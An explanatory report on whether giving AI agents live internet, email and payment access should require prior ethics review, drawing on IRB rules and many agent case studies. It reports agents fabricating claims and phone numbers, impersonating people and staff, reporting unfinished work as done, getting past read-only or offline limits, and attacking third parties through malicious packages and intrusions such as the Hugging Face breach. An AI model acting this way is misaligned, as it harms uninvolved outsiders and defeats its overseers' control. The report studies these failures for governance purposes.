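# Should giving AI agents real-world access require prior review of the experiment?

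## What are real-world affordances, and why might granting them call for review?

Suppose a research group runs a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems. The group asks the model how it would run a small shop. Some of its answers are wrong, but they affect no one outside the group. The group then gives the same model an email account, a payment card and a web browser, and asks it to run the shop. The group hasn't retrained the model, but its mistakes can now send a stranger a false promise or leave a supplier with an order that no one will collect.

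In the second week the model is working as an AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input between them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which can compare products in a web browser and then buy one. The paper points out that a chatbot deals only with its user, whereas an agent deals directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site. The agent acts by sending commands to tools, many of which connect it to what the paper calls counterparties (other people and other agents). It has live access when those services and people are real rather than copies or simulations.

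The supplier in the example is a third party, meaning a person or organisation that is affected by an experiment but neither runs it nor has enrolled in it. Medical researchers have long known about this problem. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) summarises a workshop it held on the subject in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). At the workshop, the bioethicist David Resnik listed cases such as a trial participant receiving a vaccine that can spread to others, which could expose family members who have not consented to the trial.

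The usual safeguard against foreseeable harm in research is prior review, in which someone other than the experimenters examines the plan before work starts and can refuse or change it. No institution can review everything, so each system of review needs a trigger, a feature of an experiment that makes review mandatory. For most research on people, the trigger is the presence of human subjects. Giving agents live access raises the question of whether that access should be a trigger too.

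### Capabilities and affordances

An affordance is something that the agent's setup lets it do in the world, such as browse the web, make payments, run code, open accounts or send messages. AI auditors took the term from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on AI auditing. The paper splits "capability" into three to separate what a system is able to do from what its surroundings permit.

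A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any imaginable set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it can currently obtain. A model without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but not the contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a hypothetical model that cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself but has a browser. Because it can find an online calculator, adding the numbers is a reachable capability.

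Under this scheme, the model in the shop had the absolute capability to compose a false promise in both weeks, but it could deliver one only in the second. The email account and the card also give an agent access that nobody listed, because it can use them to sign up for other services. A form on which researchers declare "email, card, browser" is therefore accurate about what they handed over but may badly understate what the agent can come to do.

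Sharkey and colleagues separately consider a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, and argue that scrutiny should rise with either. One of their main recommendations is to audit any proposal to change a system's affordances, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. They also recommend that advanced agents ask a human for permission before going online, spending money, running code or starting new copies of themselves.

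Sharkey and colleagues say that earlier auditing frameworks relied heavily on the distinction between a system's training and its deployment, the stage at which a developer releases it to users. They argue that this distinction matters for risk only because it roughly tracks the affordances a system has, and that a system may have dangerous access while it is still in training, for example when it learns from live interaction with people. A field experiment likewise gives an agent much of the access that a released product would have, even though nobody has released it. However, Sharkey and colleagues were writing about catastrophic risk from the most advanced systems, and they did not address whether the same reasoning justifies reviewing a doctoral student's experiment with an agent whose card has a fifty-dollar limit.

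Later work has refined this definition but also made the terms less consistent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) keeps the definition and adds that permissions can narrow an affordance that a task requires. For example, a browser might load only approved sites, and a mailbox might hold each message until a person approves it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, instead uses "affordances" for the system's components and design, and counts executing code as a capability. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) likewise counts as capabilities the power to act physically on the surroundings and the power to act without a human taking the final decision. Under the 2023 usage, which this report follows, both powers depend heavily on the setup. A rule about "capable agents" that left the term undefined could be read in either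 sense.

### What review boards do, and for whom

Universities already have a body for prior review, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* notes that names elsewhere include research ethics board and human research ethics committee. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. To approve a study, it must find that the risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits and the knowledge the study may yield. A single experienced reviewer may review low-risk work on an official list, but cannot reject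 a study alone. If a federal agency supports the research and no exemption or waiver applies, HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) forbids the work to begin until the institution has certified the board's approval.

The system grew out of abuses. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and from 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service withheld syphilis treatment from poor Black men in Alabama to observe the course of the disease. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to set out the ethics of research on people. HHS's *The Belmont Report*, which the commission produced in 1979, rests on respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm, and securing the most benefit for the least risk) and justice in who bears the burdens. HHS revised its regulations based on the commission's work. In 1991, according to OHRP's *Belmont Report 25th Anniversary*,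 fourteen other departments and agencies adopted the same core text, which is why it is informally called the Common Rule. The rule covers only research that federal bodies conduct, support or regulate and that involves a human subject, roughly a living person about whom the researcher obtains information in one of several specified ways.

### Four possible triggers

One case from the OHRP workshop shows why that definition matters. Daniel Nelson, a former director of human-research oversight at the US Environmental Protection Agency, described a professor of organisational behaviour who wrote to 200 leading restaurants in a big city to see how their managements would respond to a complaint. Each letter falsely claimed that a diner had contracted severe food poisoning there on an anniversary visit, which put the jobs of restaurant staff at risk. Nelson placed the study among those that would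 not ordinarily count as human-subjects research. An agent with an email account could send the same 200 letters in an afternoon. If review is required only when a study enrols participants, it can miss risks to other people the experiment affects.

Review could also depend on the research topic. Sharkey and colleagues borrow the phrase "gain-of-function" from virology for tests that deliberately draw out a model's dangerous abilities. They propose that such tests on very capable systems should eventually require certified staff and a prior risk assessment. A rule based on topic would cover work that is hazardous even in a sealed laboratory, but it would not cover the shop, because shopkeeping is not a dangerous subject.

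*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model with high capabilities as a systemic risk, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That number stays the same however people use the model, so it doesn't distinguish the quiz in the first week of the shop experiment from the business in the second. Chan and colleagues do distinguish between instances of one model, noting that separate instances, each with its own user, tools and history, may behave differently and so may deserve different treatment.

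The table applies the four triggers to five invented experiments. A "frontier" model is one of the most capable of its day.

| Experiment | Enrolled participants | Topic | Capability | Affordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers rate a small model's answers | Review | No | No | No |
| A frontier model attacks copies of real software in a sandbox | No | Review | Review | No |
| A small model emails an invented complaint to 200 restaurants | Probably not | No | No | Review |
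| A frontier model runs a shop with a card and an inbox | Probably not | No | Review | Review |
| A small model looks up train times on the live web | No | No | No | Review |

Only the affordance trigger would send the restaurant letters to review. But it would also send a timetable query to a committee unnecessarily, and it would wrongly exempt the attack on copied software, where a gap in the sandbox could give the agent live access that nobody granted, as happened in the incidents of 2026. An institution could combine triggers, as Sharkey and colleagues do in their scheme, where scrutiny rises with both capability and affordances.

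### The case for an affordance trigger, and the case against

Supporters can argue that review should depend on access because an outsider can check it easily before the experiment, and because it causes harm to strangers more directly than anything inside the model. A researcher knows in advance whether the agent will hold a payment card. She knows much less about what the model can do, since behavioural tests, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, can prove that an ability is present but not that one is absent. Basing review on access also draws attention to people whom current rules leave out. The organisers of the OHRP workshop stated that no regulatory requirement protected third parties, and strangers who do not know about an experiment cannot refuse to take part. In 2012 Carpenter and Dittrich, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, urged review boards to analyse the risk to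 people whom the researcher never meets, and to think in terms of "human harming research" instead of "human subjects research". Departments could apply that idea by requiring review whenever an agent gets live access. Sandboxed work would be exempt, which gives researchers a reason to try things there first.

Opponents can answer that live access is too common to be a useful warning sign. Many agent experiments need the web, and most of what they do there is as harmless as checking a timetable. The boards that would probably take on the reviews are already stretched. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*, on a US advisory committee for human research, reports a proposal to stop applying the Common Rule to minimal-risk studies outside federal oversight, partly because IRBs face a growing workload. A list of tools is also a crude measure of danger. *With Great Capabilities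 Come Great Responsibilities* prefers capabilities as the unit of analysis because they cover more than any specific tool, and the same browser can be used to read a page or open an account. For very capable systems, the list may instead understate the danger. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that has almost no affordances on paper, since it can only talk to researchers through a terminal, but persuades them to connect it to the internet. Review would also prevent some research. Even for their gain-of-function tests, the same group advised holding off on review until models were considerably larger than those of 2023, to avoid hampering a young field.

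## What do researchers let agents do in the open world, and what do they learn from it?

How much a review requirement would hinder science depends on what researchers can learn from live access that they can't learn from safer methods. Most researchers still test AI systems with benchmarks, large sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what AI systems can do.

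Benchmark scores can overstate ability because if a task is specified precisely enough for a computer to grade, developers can also train a model on similar tasks. The model may then do well on the test without gaining the wider skill. Test questions also leak into training data, and benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work.

Benchmark scores can also understate ability. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors) or limits how often it can send requests. A person can clear such obstacles during one long run, but not across hundreds. Some tests are also too expensive for most people to repeat many times. One in which agents running Anthropic's model Claude built a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) cost about $20,000. Benchmarks mostly measure average performance,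 but Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best an agent can do with enough money and help, because agents may soon commonly do what is barely possible today.

To find out, they recommend "open-world evaluations" alongside benchmarks, and describe them by five dimensions:

- openness: whether the agent works with live users, services or platforms
- complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks
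- number of tasks: whether there are few enough to inspect each closely
- human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the skill under test
- method of evaluation: whether the evaluators mainly read the agent's logs, instead of calculating a score over many runs

None of the five is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues count the compiler as an open-world evaluation, although the agents built it in a sandbox, and also a run in which Claude played Pokémon. An evaluation can therefore be called open-world without giving agents live access. A rule requiring review of every open-world evaluation would cover the Pokémon run but might miss a quick test of whether an agent can email complaints to restaurants.

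The group concedes that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't rank models reliably, and that one success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. For a review board weighing an experiment's risks against what it would teach, a single run usually shows that something can happen, but not how often.

### An app for the App Store

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in its programming than in whether it could handle the certificates, forms and policies involved in publishing software. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools and memory. It had administrator rights and screen control on a virtual Mac, as well as accounts for Gmail, Apple developer services and GitHub, a site for hosting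 code. The team set up the developer account and released the app to the public itself because Apple's policy reserves those steps for humans.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to development and submission and almost all the rest to repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

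People stepped in five times. Four were because of Apple's rules or infrastructure faults. For instance, the team had to restart OpenClaw after a crash and approve login prompts that Apple doesn't let software click. Only the fifth was avoidable. The agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it, and it recovered after someone prompted it.

Apple's form also asked for a phone number. The agent made one up instead of asking the team, and the team learned of this only later from the logs. The number was of a kind reserved for fiction, so it belonged to no one. But nothing in the set-up prevented the agent from picking a working number, and Apple's staff might then have called a stranger about the app. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

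Several of the team's choices protected outsiders. The team stopped its two dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue, so Apple's staff handled one test app instead of three. It checked the agent's progress every day, and the app couldn't reach the public without a person's approval. It gave its results to Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing them so that Apple could prepare for agents that submit apps in bulk. The virtual Mac kept the agent isolated, but it offered Apple little protection because the task required using Apple's systems.

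Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple after the run and don't report asking the company beforehand. The burden was one simple app, and it is hard to imagine a review board refusing the experiment. But the team decided on all these measures by itself, and another team could omit them.

Kapoor and colleagues end the paper with six recommendations for future evaluations: state what the test measures, record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent in real time, hold dry runs and report costs. They do not include ethics review before the experiment. Dry runs and monitoring can protect outsiders, although the group recommends dry runs mainly to keep faults in the set-up from spoiling the results. The group also asks AI companies to offer legal protection to independent evaluators whose tests might break their terms of service. These proposals seek more freedom to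 experiment and leave each team to judge how to protect outsiders.

### The AI Village and its emails

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025, gives its agents much broader tasks. Each agent has a computer, full internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the other agents. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that 19 models pursued 16 goals between April and December 2025. With people helping in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the organisers closed the chat to outsiders, the agents gained 98 newsletter subscribers and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed themselves, which had no control condition. During that experiment, the organisers had to step in to keep the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics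 board approval.

That autumn the agents' goals included reducing poverty and launching a popular puzzle game. Over two weeks, the agents running Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

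One of the charities, Heifer International, wrote back twice to decline a tool that the agents had built to check people's eligibility for benefits. One agent then told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew in later emails, until one agent wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The agents had sent Heifer unsolicited mail and then used its name to promote something it had turned down. A reviewer who considered only the people receiving the emails would have missed this use of Heifer's name.

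At Christmas the goal was to do random acts of kindness. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 emailed a long thank-you note to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously in public. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's public data. The agent had found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub, and had already written to two other well-known programmers that morning. A notice under the message said that the project publishes conversations with the agent by default, so even a reply asking to be left alone could have ended up online.

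Willison objected that the organisers were worrying about the wrong thing. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them email strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that the agents need accounts because the project studies real tasks, such as organising events. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but said the team had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited mail and probably should have done so during the poverty goal. He may well be right about the time, but the organisers had known about the earlier emails for at least a month, and in their November post had treated the emails mainly as evidence about whether agents lie.

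Willison first thought the organisers should have disabled the agents' Google accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere, so email would have remained what Sharkey and colleagues call a reachable capability.

The organisers have since gone further and now require agents to ask permission before contacting people or posting on websites meant for humans, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. Agents submit the recipient and the content, and the team approves a request only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents can still answer people who wrote to them first. Under this rule, a person reviews unsolicited messages before agents send them, as Willison wanted. But the reviewers are the people running the experiment, and the system depends on the agents following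 an instruction to use it.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, were more cautious when they let Claude run a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius searched the real web for products, set prices and sold to customers for real money. But the customers were Anthropic staff, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. When Claudius wrote to wholesalers, Andon Labs replied in their place without telling the agent.

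Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also cited a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. With working email, it might have taken the dispute to an outside business, but everyone affected worked for the two companies running the test.

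The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, covers shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now use a browser to compare suppliers, but it still had no way to make payments, so a person had to check each purchase. The shop began to make a profit in most weeks. Even so, Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Anthropic also lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who knew they were testing it and found ways to get free goods.

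Kapoor and colleagues report that Andon Labs has since begun a third phase. An agent called Luna has a three-year lease on a high-street shop, with instructions to run it at a profit, hire employees and design the brand. Each phase has involved people further removed from the experiment, from Anthropic's staff to journalists and then the public. A customer could now lose money through a mistake like the made-up payment account, and an employee could lose wages if Luna makes a bad decision.

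### Twenty people who knew

Some researchers studying agents with very broad permissions have mainly had them interact with people who knew they were AI agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts and lasting memory, and they could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. The team recruited twenty AI researchers to talk to the agents by email and on a private server on the messaging service Discord. It encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents by impersonating people, tricking the agents into misbehaving or exhausting their resources.

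The recruits found many problems, including agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, responded to a dispute about a secret by disabling its own email client, and nobody properly checked whether the secret was gone.

Judged by what its agents could do, the study by Shapira and colleagues looks at least as risky as the AI Village, and a rule requiring review whenever agents can use email or execute code would cover both. But Shapira and colleagues built their study around recruits, while the Village let its agents choose strangers to write to.

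### What needed live access

Apple's approval was the one result of the app experiment that a copy of its submission system couldn't have supplied. Kapoor and colleagues learned that Apple would accept an app with a sound switch that did nothing, badly formatted screenshots and a fictional phone number. The long wait, which accounted for nearly all the cost, also came from the real queue. But the agent might well have invented a phone number on a mock form with the same empty box. The group argues that a realistic copy can take so much work to build that the real environment is cheaper as well as more accurate. That is plausible for Apple's whole submission system, but less so for one form. Apple could also have agreed to the test without warning the individual reviewers, which would have kept their decision natural.

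In the AI Village, the falsehoods in the agents' emails didn't depend on anyone receiving them. Most of the 300 messages went to addresses that didn't exist, and the organisers found the false claims by reading what the agents had written. In the Heifer story, the agents distorted a real refusal, but a volunteer could have written one. The agents also invented users and testimonials when they promoted their puzzle game, where they had no such reply to distort.

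The Village did need real people to learn how the public would respond. Binksmith admitted that the reaction to the Christmas emails was more negative than the team had predicted, and volunteers would have been a poor substitute, because mail that someone has agreed to receive isn't unsolicited. The team could have surveyed people about how they would feel about such a note, but their answers might not have matched Pike's reaction. Live results can also be hard to interpret. In 2026 the Village's agents were more capable but raised only $510 for charity, a quarter of the previous year's total. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following along, so the total reflects the size of the audience more than the agents' abilities.

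Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models increasingly recognise tests, so defenders of live access could reply that agents behave differently when they can tell they are in a copy. But live access doesn't remove this problem. Kapoor and colleagues told their own agent that it was under evaluation, and Tekofsky quotes Google's Gemini 3 Pro describing its day in the Village as taking place "in this simulation", although the internet and the people on it were real.

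The shop's first phase suggests how much researchers can learn when the people dealing with an agent have consented. Anthropic's staff exposed the careless discounts and the invented account, and Andon Labs supplied wholesalers that looked real to the agent. Simulation was also useful. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business, but Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far" and that the real shop revealed problems nobody had expected. However, Anthropic's employees weren't ordinary customers, since they started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The recruits in *Agents of Chaos* had been asked to try to make agents misbehave too. Researchers can't learn from either group whether the public would buy from a shop like Luna's, or how the shop's employees would fare under an AI manager.

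## Who was affected when agents under test reached the live internet?

Anthropic and Andon Labs chose who would deal with their shopkeeping agent, and the AI Village's organisers knew that their agents could write to strangers. In 2026, agents also reached outsiders in tests whose designers had planned no such contact and, in some cases, believed the agents were offline. This matters for a review rule based on affordances, because the rule takes effect only when someone decides to grant an affordance.

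An agent under test can get live internet access in three ways. Experimenters can connect it on purpose, they can leave a connection open by mistake, or the agent can obtain a connection they never gave it. A researcher could declare an intentional connection on a review form. She wouldn't know about an accidental one, and she could only mention the risk that the agent might obtain its own.

### Open access by design

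In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, gave agents open internet access so they could download tools during a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI did 122 runs across seven models to compare an older simulated network with a new one. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

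Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Seventeen came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and most of them were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer, someone who decides which changes a project accepts, to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run harmful code.

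The maintainer refused the hostile contribution. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only on an isolated machine. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Its finding leaves out the burden on the maintainer, who had to judge the contribution while invented people argued for it.

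AISI gave several causes. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AISI had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, failed to revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A review board's approval could go out of date in the same way if researchers put a newer model in the same set-up.

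A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Anthropic later studied Mythos 5's behavior in the test, and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company's finding that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". This was true even when Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real developers.

Trajectory Labs, a company that studies AI safety, ran a different kind of test in October. It wanted to know whether agents would break rules when they faced an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. The problems didn't exist, and the agents had orders never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' login details and private test records,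 as TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* recounts. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents in the test at 80.)

Epoch's staff noticed the traffic, planted an endpoint (an address that accepts automated requests), and opened a channel for the agents to message them. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the endpoint and 487 messages. In some messages, the agents posed as real Epoch employees. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) confirms the impersonation and states that the agents accessed no private data.

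Trajectory hadn't asked Epoch for permission, which it has since acknowledged was a mistake, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. After the first day, the two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents still reached the real site, although Trajectory had withdrawn the access it first gave them. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests, knowing that the agents would be online, and TecnoAndroid reports more than 65,000 further requests. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

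Epoch agreed within a week of the first event, which suggests that Trajectory could easily have obtained its agreement beforehand. But Epoch studies AI and had a research interest in the outcome. A charity or a small firm might well have refused. Epoch also could consent only for itself, not for the individual employees whose names the agents had used.

### Permission to browse

In two of the year's cases, the agents initially had permission for little more than ordinary browsing, which opponents of an affordance trigger consider harmless.

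On 18 July, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The agent filled in the form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near a street listed on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but they didn't cover forms. These details come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, which covers a report Anthropic published in October.

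The police department said the tip went to spam and never reached its Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic thought Claude had been producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Claude's intention would have made little difference to a detective who followed up the tip or a passer-by who fitted the description.

The other cases in Anthropic's report involved universities and federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. One model submitted a real government form after the practice copy either failed to load or was closed by the model. Another ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. In two cases, models obtained public data that agencies charge for, once while a company researcher was using the model outside any evaluation. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious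 than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier. That seems fair as a comparison of damage, but a review form could have accurately described these tests as "browsing public webpages" without alarming any reviewer.

OpenAI's agents appear to have gone further with even less access. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki, four researchers describe about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed lookup task and allowed them to read the web but not write to it. The agents found a way to post anyway and used the wikis to trade answers. Most of the posts landed on a 25-year-old German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Its owner had to delete them, and agents sometimes posed as the site's moderators.

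Volunteers looking for similar traces soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cautions that most of these finds consist of a handful of posts and that nobody has independently confirmed many of them. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. If the four researchers are right, OpenAI gave the agents permission only to read, but they wrote to sites anyway, so the case falls between two of the three kinds of access. A rule that exempted read-only browsing would have let the experiment proceed without review.

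### Connections left open by mistake

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs such tests, had supplied the environments. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

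Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened to each organisation. The first shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered its systems and obtained login credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model probed roughly 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the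 target was real.

None of these organisations had anything to do with the exercises. The effect on the security company was the hardest to foresee, because Claude didn't know the company existed when it published the package. Even a reviewer who knew about the open internet connection couldn't have listed the people at risk.

In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) revised its account of the damage and its causes. It added that Opus 4.7 had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it described a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. In its July report, Anthropic had treated the events as closer to operational failures because it believed Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It now said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers reran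 parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same fault in the contractor Irregular's test environments also led to intrusions by other developers' models. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). Google said the model stopped in all three instances. Irregular called the fault the same issue that Anthropic and Meta had already reported. A review required only when an experiment grants agents real-world access would probably have missed all of these intrusions, because the plans described offline exercises.

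### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's July test ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

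The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that the breach exposed a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and that some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI said the breach did not affect customer data or the service itself.

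OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. Its security system flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and the engineers on duty traced the traffic to the tests but let them run, according to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026). No one had granted the agents internet access, so an affordance trigger wouldn't have covered the experiment when it began. By late June, however, the staff had information that the original plan lacked. Whether a review process could use such information to address harms that agents improvise is a separate question.

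### Who noticed, and when

The table shows how each case was discovered. Each delay runs from the agents' first known action against outsiders until the organisation responsible for the test found out.

| Case | Access | First to notice | Delay | Whom the testers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | Granted | AISI's security team; a maintainer separately refused the code | Up to three days | GitHub, the users the agent had dealt with, other affected parties |
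| Trajectory Labs' first event | Granted | Epoch AI | Less than a day | Epoch AI, the next morning |
| Philadelphia police tip | Granted | Anthropic | 72 days | The city; in the related cases, each agency and the White House |
| German wiki | Granted for reading only | The site's owner | About four weeks at most | No public notice before outsiders reported it |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | Accidental | Anthropic | About three months for the April activity, seven for the January case | Irregular and the affected organisations |
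| Irregular's tests of Gemini | Accidental | Apparently Irregular | About two months | Google and the affected companies |
| Hugging Face breach | Taken | Hugging Face | About ten days | The public, on 21 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the unusual activity on its side. Epoch also noticed its visitors without being told. Both are technology organisations with staff who can read server logs. Of the three affected organisations in Anthropic's July report, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. The Philadelphia police department's filter marked the false tip as spam, but the department learned that an AI agent had written it more than two months later and called the delay "unacceptable".

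The accidental cases took longest to discover, probably because nobody was watching for traffic they believed impossible. AISI knew its agents were online and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general network security because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic also knew its web agents were online, but took 72 days to find the police tip. Knowing that agents have live access seems to speed up discovery only if somebody also checks what they do.

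Outsiders have found some cases that nobody has admitted to. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced failed attacks on public data providers to agents. The targets, in May and June, were the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government institute. Their second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, adds attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national archives. The researchers found no sign in their data that agents had reached anything private. They reported the Canadian attempts to the government on 28 September, about four months after the first one, and according to the Associated Press they still couldn't confidently tell whose agents had made them. Without a known operator, the attempts can't be classed as granted,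 accidental or taken access, and the archives had no experimenter to complain to.

### How often it happens

AISI found that agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused messages and accounts that one agent had left on GitHub. The 8% is therefore not a reliable rate, and the 19 actions against outsiders are better read as a few connected episodes than as separate failures.

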